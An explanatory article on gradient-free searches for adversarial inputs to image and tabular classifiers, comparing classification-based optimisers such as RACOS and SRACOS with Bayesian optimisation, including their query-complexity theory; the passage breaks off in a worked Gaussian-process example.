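# Finding adversarial inputs without gradients: classification-based optimisers and Bayesian optimisation

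## Searching for adversarial inputs without gradients

An adversarial input is an input that a tester or an attacker has changed, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong or unsafe output. In the best-known cases, small changes to a photograph's pixels cause an image classifier to assign it to a different class, even though the picture looks the same to a person. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, credit the more common name, "adversarial example", to the computer scientist Christian Szegedy and co-authors. Researchers have since found such inputs for text, audio and tabular data, and they search for them to measure how robust a model is.

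A tester who has the model's weights usually searches by following a gradient. One backward pass through a neural network (backpropagation) gives the slope of the error with respect to every pixel, which shows in what direction to change each one. In many tests, however, the system is a black box, so the tester sees only its outputs and has to work through queries, each of which evaluates the system on one candidate input. The tester then has to use derivative-free optimisation, which relies only on values of the objective function. Much of the literature calls this zeroth-order optimisation, although *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reserves that name for methods that estimate a gradient from function values and then follow the estimate.

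### The problem and its loss function

Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks*, state the search as a minimisation. Let $x$ be the original image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the perturbation, a list of numbers to add to those values. The tester looks for

$$\min_{\delta} L(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ 0 \le x_j + \delta_j \le 1 \ \text{ for every pixel value } j.$$

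Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value (an $\ell_\infty$ bound), and the other condition keeps the result a valid image. *BayesOpt Adversarial Attack* (Ru, Cobb and colleagues, 2020) sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.05, or roughly 13 of the 255 brightness steps, for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes.

The bound is a proxy for the requirement that the correct answer stay the same, and it suits images better than other data. In a table of network connections, for example, a small numerical change can give a row two protocols at once, which no real connection has. Silva and colleagues therefore repair or penalise rows that break the dataset's rules.

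For $L$, Ughi and colleagues use a loss that several earlier attacks share. If $f_i$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$, and $t$ is the class that the tester wants to see, then

$$L(\delta) = \log \sum_{i \neq t} f_i(x+\delta) \; - \; \log f_t(x+\delta).$$

Ru and colleagues maximise the same expression with its sign reversed. Suppose a model has three classes (cat, dog and truck), the picture shows a cat, and the tester wants the answer "dog". With natural logarithms, four candidates might score as follows.

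| Candidate | Cat | Dog | Truck | Loss $L$ | Winning class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2.44 | cat |
| A | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.62 | cat |
| B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.08 | dog |
| C | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | −1.10 | dog |

Since the probabilities add up to one, the loss equals $\log((1-p)/p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the target class. It falls as $p$ rises and reaches zero at $p = 1/2$. Candidate A still fails, but its loss is far below that of the original picture, so an optimiser can treat it as progress. Candidate B succeeds although its loss is still positive, because "dog" only has to be more probable than each other class, not than all of them combined. A negative loss guarantees success, but a candidate with a small positive loss may or may not succeed, so the search program has to check the winning class at every query.

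The example is a targeted search, in which the tester names the wrong class in advance. In an untargeted search, any wrong class will do, so Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, maximise the log-probability of the most probable wrong class minus that of the correct class, which is above zero exactly when the model errs. Untargeted search is easier, and success in it sometimes means little. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that mistakes a German shepherd for a Doberman.

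### Where gradients are missing

The clearest case of unavailable gradients is a remote service. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) gives Google Cloud Vision and Clarifai as examples of commercial classifiers that let anyone upload an image and get a prediction. The network behind such a service may be differentiable, but the tester has no access to it.

In other systems, one step has no useful derivative, even for the owner. Image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a perturbation must still work after rounding, and a rounding function is flat except where it jumps from one whole number to the next. JPEG compression involves the same kind of rounding. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) study how rounding affects published attacks and argue that gradient-based methods cannot solve the whole-number version of the problem.

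Tree ensembles have no useful gradient. A decision tree sends an input through a series of threshold tests to a leaf with a fixed value, and random forests and boosted trees combine up to hundreds of such values. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) explain in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* that the prediction is therefore constant within regions of the input space, which can be large. The usual gradient estimator can still find a slope, because it compares the loss at random points around the current input and so approximates the gradient of a smoothed version of the loss. *SoK* (2023), a survey of black-box attacks, thus goes a little too far in concluding that estimating a gradient is illogical for non-differentiable models. However, if the random points are too close to the input, nearly all of them fall in the same constant region and the estimate is zero.

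Simulators raise the same difficulty. A tester may vary the settings of a simulated road, run the simulation and read off one number, such as the smallest distance between the car and an obstacle, but has no formula to differentiate. Liu and colleagues describe the general problem as optimising an objective that may have no closed form and permits only function evaluations.

Finally, a defence can hide gradients. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms. Some defences contain operations that have no derivative or are numerically unstable, some randomise the input or the network so that a single gradient sample is misleading, and some chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against black-box testers instead. It alters the probabilities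 that a classifier returns by a bounded amount, without changing the winning class, so that the slope a tester infers from them points away from the true one.

### When gradients are worth recovering

A missing gradient can often be recovered, and derivative-free search is then the wrong main tool. Suppose a system applies a rounding or denoising step $g$ and then a network $f$. Athalye and colleagues run $g$ as usual on the forward pass but replace it with the identity function on the backward pass, since $g(x)$ is close to $x$. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. Using this substitution and related techniques, they defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partially. Bu and colleagues are therefore right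 about rounding in the exact problem, but a tester who has the weights can usually get around the obstacle, provided that the final image still works after rounding.

Searches that use gradients need far fewer steps. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, gradient-based searches on CIFAR-10 or the larger ImageNet generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations when each pixel may change by 8/255. It is not unusual for black-box searches to need more than 100,000 queries. In *CARE* (2024), a comparison for security applications, the strongest gradient-free attack on a small neural network succeeded on 85.97% of inputs, while a single-step gradient attack succeeded on 99.48%. On models without usable gradients, a label-only method called HSJA had an average success rate of over 95%.

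Tree ensembles have no gradients, but a tester who can read the trees can search them directly instead of using a general black-box method. Zhang and colleagues' search moves from one combination of leaves to a neighbouring one that differs in a single tree. On a boosted-tree classifier of handwritten digits, it took 0.237 seconds per image and found perturbations 2.07 times as large as the smallest possible. HSJA, which only queries the model, took 1.8 seconds and found perturbations 8.36 times as large as the minimum.

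When a model's weights are available, the one good reason still to run a derivative-free search is to check the result of a gradient-based search. The derivative-free search has less information, so it should almost always do worse. If it does better, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats this as strong evidence that the model is masking its gradients and that the gradient-based test has overstated the model's robustness.

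### Feedback, budgets and success rates

The difficulty of a black-box search depends first on what a query returns. With score feedback, the system returns a probability for every class, as in the table above, while with label-only feedback it returns just the most probable class. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (2019) gives a loss for label-only feedback, which is −1 if the system returns the target class and 1 otherwise. The original cat picture and candidate A both have a loss of 1, so the loss doesn't reflect the progress between them. Small trial steps also tend to leave the label unchanged, which makes finite differences zero, as *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) points out when proposing a smoother substitute objective.

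Label-only searches commonly start with an input that already gets the wrong label, such as a real picture of a dog, and then move it closer to the original. This takes many queries. Ru and colleagues cite a comparison in which one such method, Boundary Attack, took about 72 times as many queries as a score-based genetic algorithm to fool an undefended ImageNet model.

The query budget is the maximum number of queries the tester may make for one input. A search that uses them all without success counts as a failure. Shukla and colleagues found that earlier papers typically allowed 10,000 or 100,000 queries, and they studied searches with fewer than 200. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) reports a test with 1,000,000 queries on a digit classifier trained to resist attack.

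The success rate is the share of test inputs for which the search finds an adversarial input within the budget. Shukla and colleagues leave out images that the model misclassifies from the start, since these would count as successes without any search. Some papers instead report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst permitted change. A search can only overestimate robust accuracy, because it may miss perturbations that cause misclassification.

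Query counts can mislead without the success rate, because researchers usually compute the mean or median over successful searches alone. This favours methods that solve only the easy cases. In a test on handwritten digits with a budget of 1,000 queries, Ru and colleagues recorded a median of 128 for ZOO, an early gradient-estimation attack, and 229 for its successor AutoZOOM. However, ZOO succeeded in only 1% of cases, compared with 99% for AutoZOOM.

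### A smaller search space

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 variables. An ImageNet picture at the common input size of 299 × 299 × 3 has 268,203. Estimating a gradient one variable at a time takes two queries per variable, so a single step on the ImageNet picture would take 536,406 queries.

Most black-box searches therefore work in a reduced search space. Tu and colleagues optimise a small perturbation and use a fixed decoder to enlarge it to full size before each query. The decoder can be a neural network trained beforehand on other images, or plain bilinear upsampling, which computes each full-size value as a weighted average of the nearest values on the coarse grid. The trained decoder saved more queries, but the bilinear one needs no training. For CIFAR-10, a 14 × 14 × 3 grid has 588 variables, about a fifth of the full 3,072. If every value on the grid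 lies within $\varepsilon$, averaging keeps every full-size value within $\varepsilon$ too.

Tu and colleagues justify the reduction with a convergence result for gradient estimation. For convex losses, the error after $T$ iterations shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/T}$, where $d$ is the number of variables, so a fifth of the variables should need about a fifth of the iterations. The losses of real classifiers are not convex, but similar rates hold for non-convex problems. The argument also holds only if the smaller space still contains an adversarial perturbation. Shukla and colleagues suggest it should, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so a perturbation made of broad patches loses little effectiveness.

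But a coarse grid cannot produce fine patterns, and a fine grid again leaves many dimensions to search. Ru and colleagues tried grids from 6 × 6 × 3 to 18 × 18 × 3 and found that the grid size with the highest success rate varied from picture to picture. A search in a reduced space may therefore fail because the grid was unsuitable, even if the model is not robust.

### Present use and the competing methods

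Robustness testing without gradients is now common for tabular data, where tree ensembles are widespread. Silva and colleagues built AURORA, an open-source tool with five perturbation methods, four of which only need to query the model, and tried it on a boosted-tree model that detects network intrusions. Older toolboxes such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, Foolbox and Azure Counterfit also generate adversarial inputs. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) adds a label-only search for structured data.

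Designers of defences use the same searches to test their own work. Javeri and colleagues tested theirs with four query-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. Optimisation researchers use finding adversarial inputs as a benchmark problem. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) reports a threefold speed-up, measured in iterations, over a standard gradient estimator in attacks on a small digit classifier.

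Researchers disagree about how to use a limited number of queries. Bu and colleagues favour classification-based optimisation, the approach of the RACOS family, which learns to separate good candidates from bad ones and samples from the region it classifies as good. Shukla and colleagues argue for Bayesian optimisation as a standard baseline for black-box attacks, especially when few queries are allowed. This method fits a probabilistic model of the objective and uses it to choose the most useful next query. The third position is that neither kind of learning is necessary, because gradient estimation and random search, which Javeri and colleagues list as the common approaches, are simpler and already find adversarial inputs with an acceptable number of queries.

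## The case for classification-based search

Researchers who favour classification-based search argue that a tester needs only one input that fools the model, and any perturbation with a negative loss does this. The exact loss at that point does not matter, nor does the shape of the loss elsewhere. It should therefore be enough to learn where good candidates lie, without modelling the whole loss function.

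A sublevel set contains all candidates whose loss is at or below a threshold. In *Scalable Acceleration for Classification-Based Derivative-Free Optimization*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a search should be able to learn one sublevel set from fewer queries than the whole loss function, because the set contains less information. The function determines all its sublevel sets, but one of them is not enough to determine the function. In *Derivative-Free Optimization via Classification*, Yu, Qian and Hu (2016), who introduced RACOS (randomised coordinate shrinking), group classification-based search with other methods that learn a model and sample from it. The cross-entropy method may use a Gaussian distribution as its model, Bayesian optimisation uses a Gaussian process, and RACOS uses a classifier that divides the search space into a good and a bad part.

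Only the order of the losses therefore matters. In the cat picture example, a threshold of 0.5 makes candidates B and C good (losses of 0.08 and −1.10) and makes candidate A and the original picture bad. A classifier trained on these labels cannot use the fact that C is much better than B. If the threshold depends on rank, the search behaves identically whether the tester minimises the logarithmic loss or maximises the probability of the target class. The tester doesn't have to choose between the two, but the search discards part of what each query returns. With label-only feedback, where all failures have the same loss, the classifier has nothing to learn from until a candidate succeeds.

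RACOS has already been used to test neural networks. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) uses it to search for inputs that violate a stated property of a network, for example that one output never exceeds another. The search maximises or minimises the relevant output over the permitted inputs. The paper chooses RACOS because the gradient of a network with ReLU units does not exist everywhere and because the algorithm learns from earlier tests. The gradient argument is weak, since developers routinely train such networks by following gradients. The ability to learn from earlier tests matters more when only queries are available. *Derivative-Free Optimization* (Yu, Qian and Hu, 2025) covers classification-based search at book length.

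### How RACOS builds its box

RACOS searches a space where each variable has a lower and an upper limit. This suits adversarial testing well, because a bound on the change to each pixel value has the same form. With the settings Yu and colleagues used in all their experiments, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Draw 100 points at random from the whole search space and query them.
2. Label the points at or below a threshold as good and the rest as bad. The published threshold leaves only the best point good.
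3. Pick a good point at random and start with a box that covers the whole space.
4. As long as any bad point lies in the box, pick a random coordinate and a random bad point. Cut the box at a random value between the good point and the bad point on that coordinate, and keep the side with the good point.
5. Keep at most $M$ coordinates free, chosen at random, and fix all the others at the good point's values.
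6. With probability 0.95, draw a new point from what remains of the box. Otherwise, draw it from the whole space.

Steps 3 to 6 run once for each new point, so a batch of 100 points comes from 100 different random boxes. The program then queries the batch and returns to step 2.

To illustrate steps 3 and 4 in the unit square, suppose the good point is (0.30, 0.60) and the bad points are (0.80, 0.50), (0.40, 0.90) and (0.10, 0.20). Three cuts are enough to exclude every bad point from the box.

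| Bad point | Coordinate | Range for the cut | Cut | Area left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.50) | $x_1$ | 0.30 to 0.80 | $x_1 \le 0.5$ | 0.50 |
| (0.40, 0.90) | $x_2$ | 0.60 to 0.90 | $x_2 \le 0.7$ | 0.35 |
| (0.10, 0.20) | $x_1$ | 0.10 to 0.30 | $x_1 \ge 0.2$ | 0.21 |

The final box runs from 0.2 to 0.5 in $x_1$ and from 0 to 0.7 in $x_2$. If the program sampled from it directly, without step 5, a small region inside the box would be about 91 times as likely to receive the next query as a region of the same size outside. Other random choices would have given a different box. For example, if the last cut had been on $x_2$ instead, keeping $x_2 \ge 0.4$, the box would have run from 0 to 0.5 in $x_1$ and from 0.4 to 0.7 in $x_2$, with an area of 0.15.

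Sampling from a box is simple because the program draws each coordinate from its own interval. Yu and colleagues point out that sampling from an arbitrary region is much harder. RACOS also handles binary variables. For these, it fixes randomly chosen coordinates at the good point's values, one at a time, instead of cutting intervals, until every bad point is outside the region.

### What one free coordinate implies

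Yu and colleagues set $M$ to 1. In the example, step 5 then leaves a line segment on which either $x_2$ stays at 0.60 while $x_1$ varies between 0.2 and 0.5, or $x_1$ stays at 0.30 while $x_2$ varies between 0 and 0.7. Since only the best point counts as good, every draw from the box is that point with one coordinate changed.

This is close to random coordinate search, which picks a variable at random, tries a new value and keeps any improvement. The classifier only adds limits on the interval from which the new value is drawn, and with many variables it rarely does so. If the 99 bad points of the first batch are evenly spread, an average cut removes about half of those still in the box, so around seven cuts remove them all. In the reduced search space of 588 variables for CIFAR-10 pictures, at least 580 or so variables then keep their full range, and the variable being changed is almost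 certainly one of them.

The same calculation suggests why a small $M$ is sensible. A box that excludes 99 evenly spread points covers very roughly a hundredth of the space, whatever the number of variables. In 588 dimensions, such a box spans the full range of nearly every variable, so a draw with all coordinates free would replace nearly every coordinate of the best point with a random value. Fixing most coordinates keeps the search near a point that already works fairly well.

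However, the batch version progresses slowly. Apart from the occasional lucky draw from the whole space, each batch of 100 queries changes one coordinate of the best point. A budget of 10,000 queries allows 100 batches, and the first only supplies the starting point, so the search can change at most 99 of the 588 variables. Binary variables waste further queries, because the single free coordinate has only two possible values and half the draws repeat the good point.

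### The sequential version

Hu, Qian and Yu (2017), in *Sequential Classification-Based Optimization for Direct Policy Search*, removed the need for a fresh batch. Their algorithm, SRACOS, draws and queries one new point per step, then puts it in the training set in place of an old one, so the next box reflects the result. After 100 initial queries, a budget of 10,000 leaves 9,900 chances to update the best point, compared with 99 in the batch version.

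SRACOS has three rules for choosing which old point to discard: the worst one, a random one, or the one farthest from the best point so far. Suppose the three bad points in the example have losses of 1.9, 1.2 and 2.3, in the order of the table, and the good point has a loss of 0.6. A new draw at (0.30, 0.45) has a loss of 0.4 and becomes the good point. The worst-point rule then discards (0.10, 0.20), while the farthest-point rule discards (0.80, 0.50), which is 0.50 away from the new best point.

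The choice affects later boxes because, without (0.10, 0.20), nothing prevents the next box from extending into the lower left corner, where the search has already found a high loss. The training set is also small and biased, because most of its points come from earlier boxes. Han and colleagues therefore describe SRACOS as even more radical than RACOS, which already does without accurate classifiers, but they add that SRACOS outperforms RACOS under a mild restriction.

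Hu and colleagues designed SRACOS for direct policy search, in which the variables are a controller's parameters and the objective is the total reward it earns. An environment often evaluates only one controller at a time, much as a remote classifier may answer queries one at a time. They tested SRACOS with neural networks as controllers, on keeping a simulated helicopter hovering and on control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of reinforcement learning benchmarks. SRACOS earned more total reward than the cross-entropy method, Bayesian optimisation and CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts a Gaussian sampling distribution. The Gym comparison ran for 2,000 iterations, according to the project's code page, *RACOS*.

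These results support the sequential design for problems with a few thousand evaluations and no usable gradient. They are weaker evidence about adversarial inputs, where the search can stop at the first success and nothing corresponds to a controller's total reward. *ZOOpt* (2018) makes SRACOS the default for continuous problems, and *Asynchronous classification based optimization* introduces ASRACOS, which extends it to parallel evaluation.

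### How many queries the theory promises

Yu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They measure query complexity, the number of queries a search needs to find a sufficiently good point with high probability. Let $G$ be the set of points whose loss is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the minimum, $|G|$ its share of the search space, and $q$ the accepted probability of failure. Uniform random search hits $G$ with probability $|G|$ at each draw, so it needs about $\ln(1/q)/|G|$ queries. If one point in 10,000 is good enough and the tester accepts a 5% risk of failure, that is about 30,000 queries.

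For classification-based search, the theorem divides this number by a speed-up factor $S$, up to a constant:

$$N = O\!\left(\frac{1}{S\,|G|}\ln\frac{1}{q}\right), \qquad S = (1-\lambda) + \frac{\lambda}{\gamma T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\frac{1-\theta-R_k/(1-\lambda)}{|A_k|}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the probability of sampling from the region that the classifier labels good (0.95 in RACOS), $T$ is the number of rounds, and $|A_k|$ is the share of the space that the true sublevel set occupies in round $k$. $R_k$ is the probability that the classifier mislabels a point drawn from the search's sampling distribution. The other two quantities, $\theta$ and $\gamma$, are the theorem's main contribution.

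The error-target dependence $\theta$ bounds the difference between the share of the whole space that the classifier mislabels and the share of $G$ that it mislabels. If $\theta$ is zero, a near-optimal point is exactly as likely to be mislabelled as any other, so errors do no special harm to the search. The shrinking rate $\gamma$ limits the region labelled good to at most $\gamma$ times the size of the true sublevel set. A small region concentrates the queries, which helps as long as the region still contains part of $G$.

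For instance, suppose the sublevel set covers 1% of the space in every round, with $\gamma = 0.5$, $\theta = 0.2$ and $R_k = 0.01$. The fraction in the sum is then 0.6/0.01 = 60, and $S$ is about 114. Random search's 30,000 queries fall to roughly 260, ignoring the unknown constant. But this gain depends on an accurate classifier. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the formula multiplies the classifier's error rate by 20, so an error rate of 4% reduces the fraction to zero and leaves $S = 0.05$. The search then needs 20 times as many queries as random search, because only one draw in 20 comes from the whole space.

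RACOS is designed to keep both quantities small. Random cuts are meant to prevent the mistakes from concentrating on the best points, and fixing coordinates shrinks the region. However, the theorem takes $\theta$ and $\gamma$ as given and does not establish their values for the boxes RACOS builds.

From the theorem, Yu and colleagues derive conditions under which the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of variables and with $1/\tau$. One condition, which they call local Lipschitz continuity, places the loss between two bowls around its minimum $z^*$:

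$$a\,\|z-z^*\|^{\alpha} \;\le\; L(z)-L(z^*) \;\le\; b\,\|z-z^*\|^{\beta} \quad \text{for every point } z,$$

with positive constants $a$, $b$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Polynomial growth would be a large improvement on random search. Halving the distance within which a point counts as good enough divides the volume of the target by $2^{588}$ when there are 588 variables.

Adversarial losses may not satisfy this condition, because it requires a single best point and the output of a tree ensemble is constant over whole regions. A second condition, based on how many small balls fit into or cover the near-optimal set, can allow for these flat regions. Both results also assume a classifier whose error falls roughly in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of training points. RACOS is not guaranteed to reach that rate, because a box cannot match a curved sublevel set however many points the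 search collects.

Setting $M = 1$ also causes a difficulty in continuous spaces, because the theorem compares volumes and the resulting region is a line segment, which has zero volume in two or more dimensions. The theory therefore does not directly describe the algorithm that Yu and colleagues ran on continuous problems. It explains why small, randomly placed regions could help, but the case for the published settings rests on experiments.

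### Where the sequential bound breaks down

SRACOS has a similar bound, and Han and colleagues object to it on two grounds. In their restatement, the numerator in the sum becomes

$$1-\theta-R_k-V\sqrt{K_k/2},$$

where $V$ is the volume of the search space and $K_k$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the sampling distribution departs from a uniform one.

The numerator can be zero or negative. It is never larger than $1-\theta-E_k$, where $E_k$ is the share of the whole space that the classifier mislabels. A small $\theta$ does not guarantee a small $E_k$, because the classifier may be badly wrong about both the target and the rest of the space. The proof divides by this quantity, so the inequality fails once it drops to zero. Han and colleagues see this as a challenge to the principle behind SRACOS, because small and biased training sets are likely to produce inaccurate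 classifiers.

On the unit square, the problem seems to extend beyond hopeless classifiers. For the box of area 0.21 and $\lambda = 0.95$, the term with the square root is already 0.82, which leaves at most 0.18 for $\theta$ and the error rate together. For a box that covers a tenth of the square, the term slightly exceeds 1, so the numerator is negative even if the classifier makes no mistakes. The bound therefore stops working for small boxes, which are the source of the method's advantage.

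The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Han and colleagues consider a classifier that labels exactly the set $G$ as good in every round. It makes many errors relative to the much larger sublevel set, and $\theta$ is large because none of those errors falls on $G$. The bound is therefore poor, even though every draw from the region labelled good succeeds. If each step draws from that region with probability $\lambda = 0.95$, the chance of failure is at most 5% after one step and 0.25% after two.

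Their repair replaces $\theta$ and the error rate with a single quantity, the hypothesis-target shattering rate $\eta$. This is the share of $G$ that lies inside the region labelled good. If every region contains at least a share $\eta$ of the target and covers at most a share $p$ of the space, the speed-up over random search is essentially

$$S = \lambda\,\frac{\eta}{p} + (1-\lambda).$$

In the example, where $p = 0.21$, the formula gives a speed-up of 4.6 for a box that contains the whole target and 2.3 for a box that contains half of it. At $\eta = 0.21$ the speed-up is exactly 1, so the box is no better than random search. A box helps only if it contains a larger share of the target than of the space, regardless of how well it matches the sublevel set.

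This better explains why an inaccurate classifier can be useful, but it depends on $\eta$, which the tester cannot measure during a search because the target's location is unknown. The result also requires the same minimum share in every round. Han and colleagues acknowledge that it is not trivial to work out how well a family of classifiers captures the target in non-convex black-box problems, and they rely on experiments to support the claim that RACOS boxes capture it well enough. Their description of the box-building step omits fixing coordinates, so the repaired theory does not settle the $M = 1$ case either.

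The analysis led to a modified algorithm, RACE-CARS, which adds a second kind of shrinking to SRACOS. At random steps, it reduces the region from which it draws most new points to a smaller box centred on the best point so far. In one configuration for problems with 50 variables, each reduction multiplies the side length by 0.9 and occurs with probability 0.01 per step. Over 5,000 queries that makes about 50 reductions, after which the side is about 0.5% of its original length. The theorem guarantees faster search as long as the shrunken region still contains part of the target. That condition fails if the best point so far is in the wrong part of the space.

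### The case for accurate classifiers

Hashimoto, Yadlowsky and Duchi (2018), in *Derivative free optimization via repeated classification*, want classifiers that predict the sublevel set accurately, rather than crude boxes, and that reject a point only when the evidence is clear. They have a different kind of problem in mind, such as measuring how strongly proteins bind to DNA, where a laboratory can test thousands of sequences at once but each round takes so long that only a few rounds are possible.

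The algorithm gives every candidate a weight and draws each batch in proportion to the weights. After each round, it trains one classifier, rejects the candidates that the classifier places above the threshold, and reduces their weights. If the classifier is always right, the threshold is the median, and each rejected candidate loses half its weight, the best candidate's share of the total weight grows by a factor of at least 4/3 per round. At that rate, a search among a million candidates takes about 48 rounds to concentrate on the best one. Deleting rejected candidates would take about 20 rounds, but a single classifier error could then permanently remove the best candidate.

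Reducing weights allows for some mistakes. If each classifier rejects half of the current total weight, the method can still converge at a linear rate, which in optimisation means exponentially fast, as long as it wrongly rejects the best candidate in fewer than a quarter of the rounds. Hashimoto and colleagues keep such errors rare by using selective classification. In its ideal form, the program considers every classifier of a given type that fits the data perfectly, and rejects a point only if all of them classify it as bad.

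Checking this agreement exactly can require retraining the classifier twice for each point, so the method approximates it with the bootstrap. It trains many copies of the classifier on randomly reweighted data and rejects a point only when all the copies reject it. In a small demonstration with a linear function on a square and eight observations, an ordinary linear classifier rejected many points too early and could miss the minimum, depending on where the search started. The bootstrap version rejected points more cautiously and found the minimum more consistently. Random forests, which also train many trees on resampled data, approximated the ideal rule surprisingly well. The paper reports better results than other methods on simulated functions, standard benchmarks, DNA binding and aerofoil design, without any tuning.

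Hashimoto and colleagues criticise the theory of Yu and colleagues for assuming a classifier that never misclassifies points near the optimum, which they say makes the problem trivial. A positive $\theta$ permits some errors there, so the criticism is too strong if taken literally, but they have identified a real weakness. For the 2016 bound to offer a speed-up, the region labelled good must keep some share of the near-optimal points, however small the tolerance, and keeping them is most of what a search has to achieve. Han and colleagues make the same assumption explicitly in their shattering rate, so the objection applies to their repair too.

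The main guarantee for accurate classifiers requires that the chosen type of classifier can represent the sublevel sets exactly and that there is enough data to find the right one. For a linear function of $d$ variables, the required number of samples grows slightly faster than $d^{3/2}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 14,000 samples for 588 variables, more than the 10,000 queries that many image attacks allow. Han and colleagues note that the bootstrap method has been shown to work only on low-dimensional problems.

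Much of the disagreement comes from how long a classifier's mistakes last. The weighting scheme uses one classifier for a whole batch, and its errors carry over into all later rounds, so caution is worthwhile. RACOS builds a new box for every point and then discards it, so a box that misses the target usually wastes one query. An adversarial search with a few thousand sequential queries is closer to the setting SRACOS was designed for. A tester who can send thousands of queries at once, in a space of few variables, has better reason to train an accurate classifier.

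Hashimoto and colleagues also show that their method can run without numerical losses, using comparisons of which of two candidates is better in place of a threshold on loss values. This would suit a system that ranks outputs without returning scores, or a test in which people judge which of two altered inputs comes closer to causing a failure.

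## The case for Bayesian optimisation

RACOS and SRACOS both discard information from past queries. Advocates of Bayesian optimisation consider this wasteful when each query takes a lot of resources. They think the best way to use every past result in choosing the next query is to fit a statistical model that predicts any candidate's score and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The search can then query candidates whose predicted score is high, or whose score is uncertain enough that it could be high.

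Frazier (2018) writes in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* that the method suits problems with a continuous objective, a simple permitted region (a box, for example), usually no more than 20 variables, and a budget of a few hundred evaluations. The budget is limited because an evaluation may take hours, cost money, or require an answer from a person who will answer only a limited number of questions. For attacks on deployed classifiers, Ru and colleagues add the risk that a defence detects the queries.

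*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian optimisation over other black-box optimisers when each evaluation takes substantial time or resources and the results are noisy. The paper cites comparisons on synthetic functions, machine-learning tasks and controllers in which Bayesian optimisation needed fewer evaluations than the alternatives. However, it also cites two methods with non-probabilistic models that matched or nearly matched Bayesian optimisation, so having a model of the objective may matter more than whether that model is Bayesian. The argument is also much weaker for a classifier running on the tester's own computer, because the classifier may process a query faster than the search can update its model.

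### A model of the score

Bayesian optimisation usually maximises a function, so let $h(z)$ be a score such as the negative loss. The candidate $z$ lists the variables the search controls, for instance the values on a coarse pixel grid.

Before the first query, the tester chooses a prior, a probability distribution over the functions $h$ might be. Under a Gaussian process prior, the scores at any finite set of candidates have a joint normal distribution. A mean function gives the expected score at each candidate, and most users set it to a constant, or to zero after rescaling the scores. A kernel $k(z,z')$ gives the covariance between the scores of two candidates. This covariance is large for nearby candidates and small for distant ones, because the tester expects similar perturbations to have similar effects.

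The two most common kernels are the squared exponential and the Matérn-5/2:

$$k_{\mathrm{SE}}(z,z') = s^2 e^{-r^2/2}, \qquad k_{5/2}(z,z') = s^2\left(1+\sqrt5\,r+\tfrac53 r^2\right)e^{-\sqrt5\,r}, \qquad r^2=\sum_i \frac{(z_i-z_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}.$$

The variance $s^2$ sets the typical size of fluctuations in the score. The length scale $\ell_i$ is roughly the distance over which the score changes noticeably along variable $i$. With unit variance, two points one length scale apart have a covariance of 0.61 under the squared exponential kernel and 0.52 under the Matérn-5/2. The kernels differ mainly in smoothness, since the squared exponential implies a function with derivatives of every order and the Matérn-5/2 implies only two. Shukla and colleagues and Ru and colleagues both chose the Matérn-5/2 for their attacks on image classifiers. Stenger and colleagues find neither kernel clearly better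 in comparisons on tuning problems and recommend either.

After $n$ queries, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior. Let $y$ be the list of observed scores, $K$ the table of covariances between the candidates already queried, $k_n(z)$ the list of their covariances with a new candidate $z$, and $v$ the variance of any noise in the answers. For a prior mean of zero, the score at $z$ then has a normal distribution with mean and variance

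$$\mu_n(z) = k_n(z)^\top (K+vI)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma_n^2(z) = k(z,z) - k_n(z)^\top (K+vI)^{-1} k_n(z).$$

For a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, $v$ is zero. The predicted mean is a weighted sum of all past scores, and the computation time grows with the cube of the number of queries. The variance starts at the prior value and falls near points that have already been queried. The variance formula does not include the observed scores $y$, so with a fixed kernel the uncertainty depends only on which points have been queried, and a surprising answer does not increase it.

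### Two candidates scored by hand

A simple example has one variable, a squared exponential kernel with length scale 0.2 and unit variance, and two noise-free observations, a score of 0 at $z=0.2$ and a score of 1 at $z=0.8$. These points are three length scales apart, so their covariance is only 0.011 and the matrix $K$ is almost the identity.

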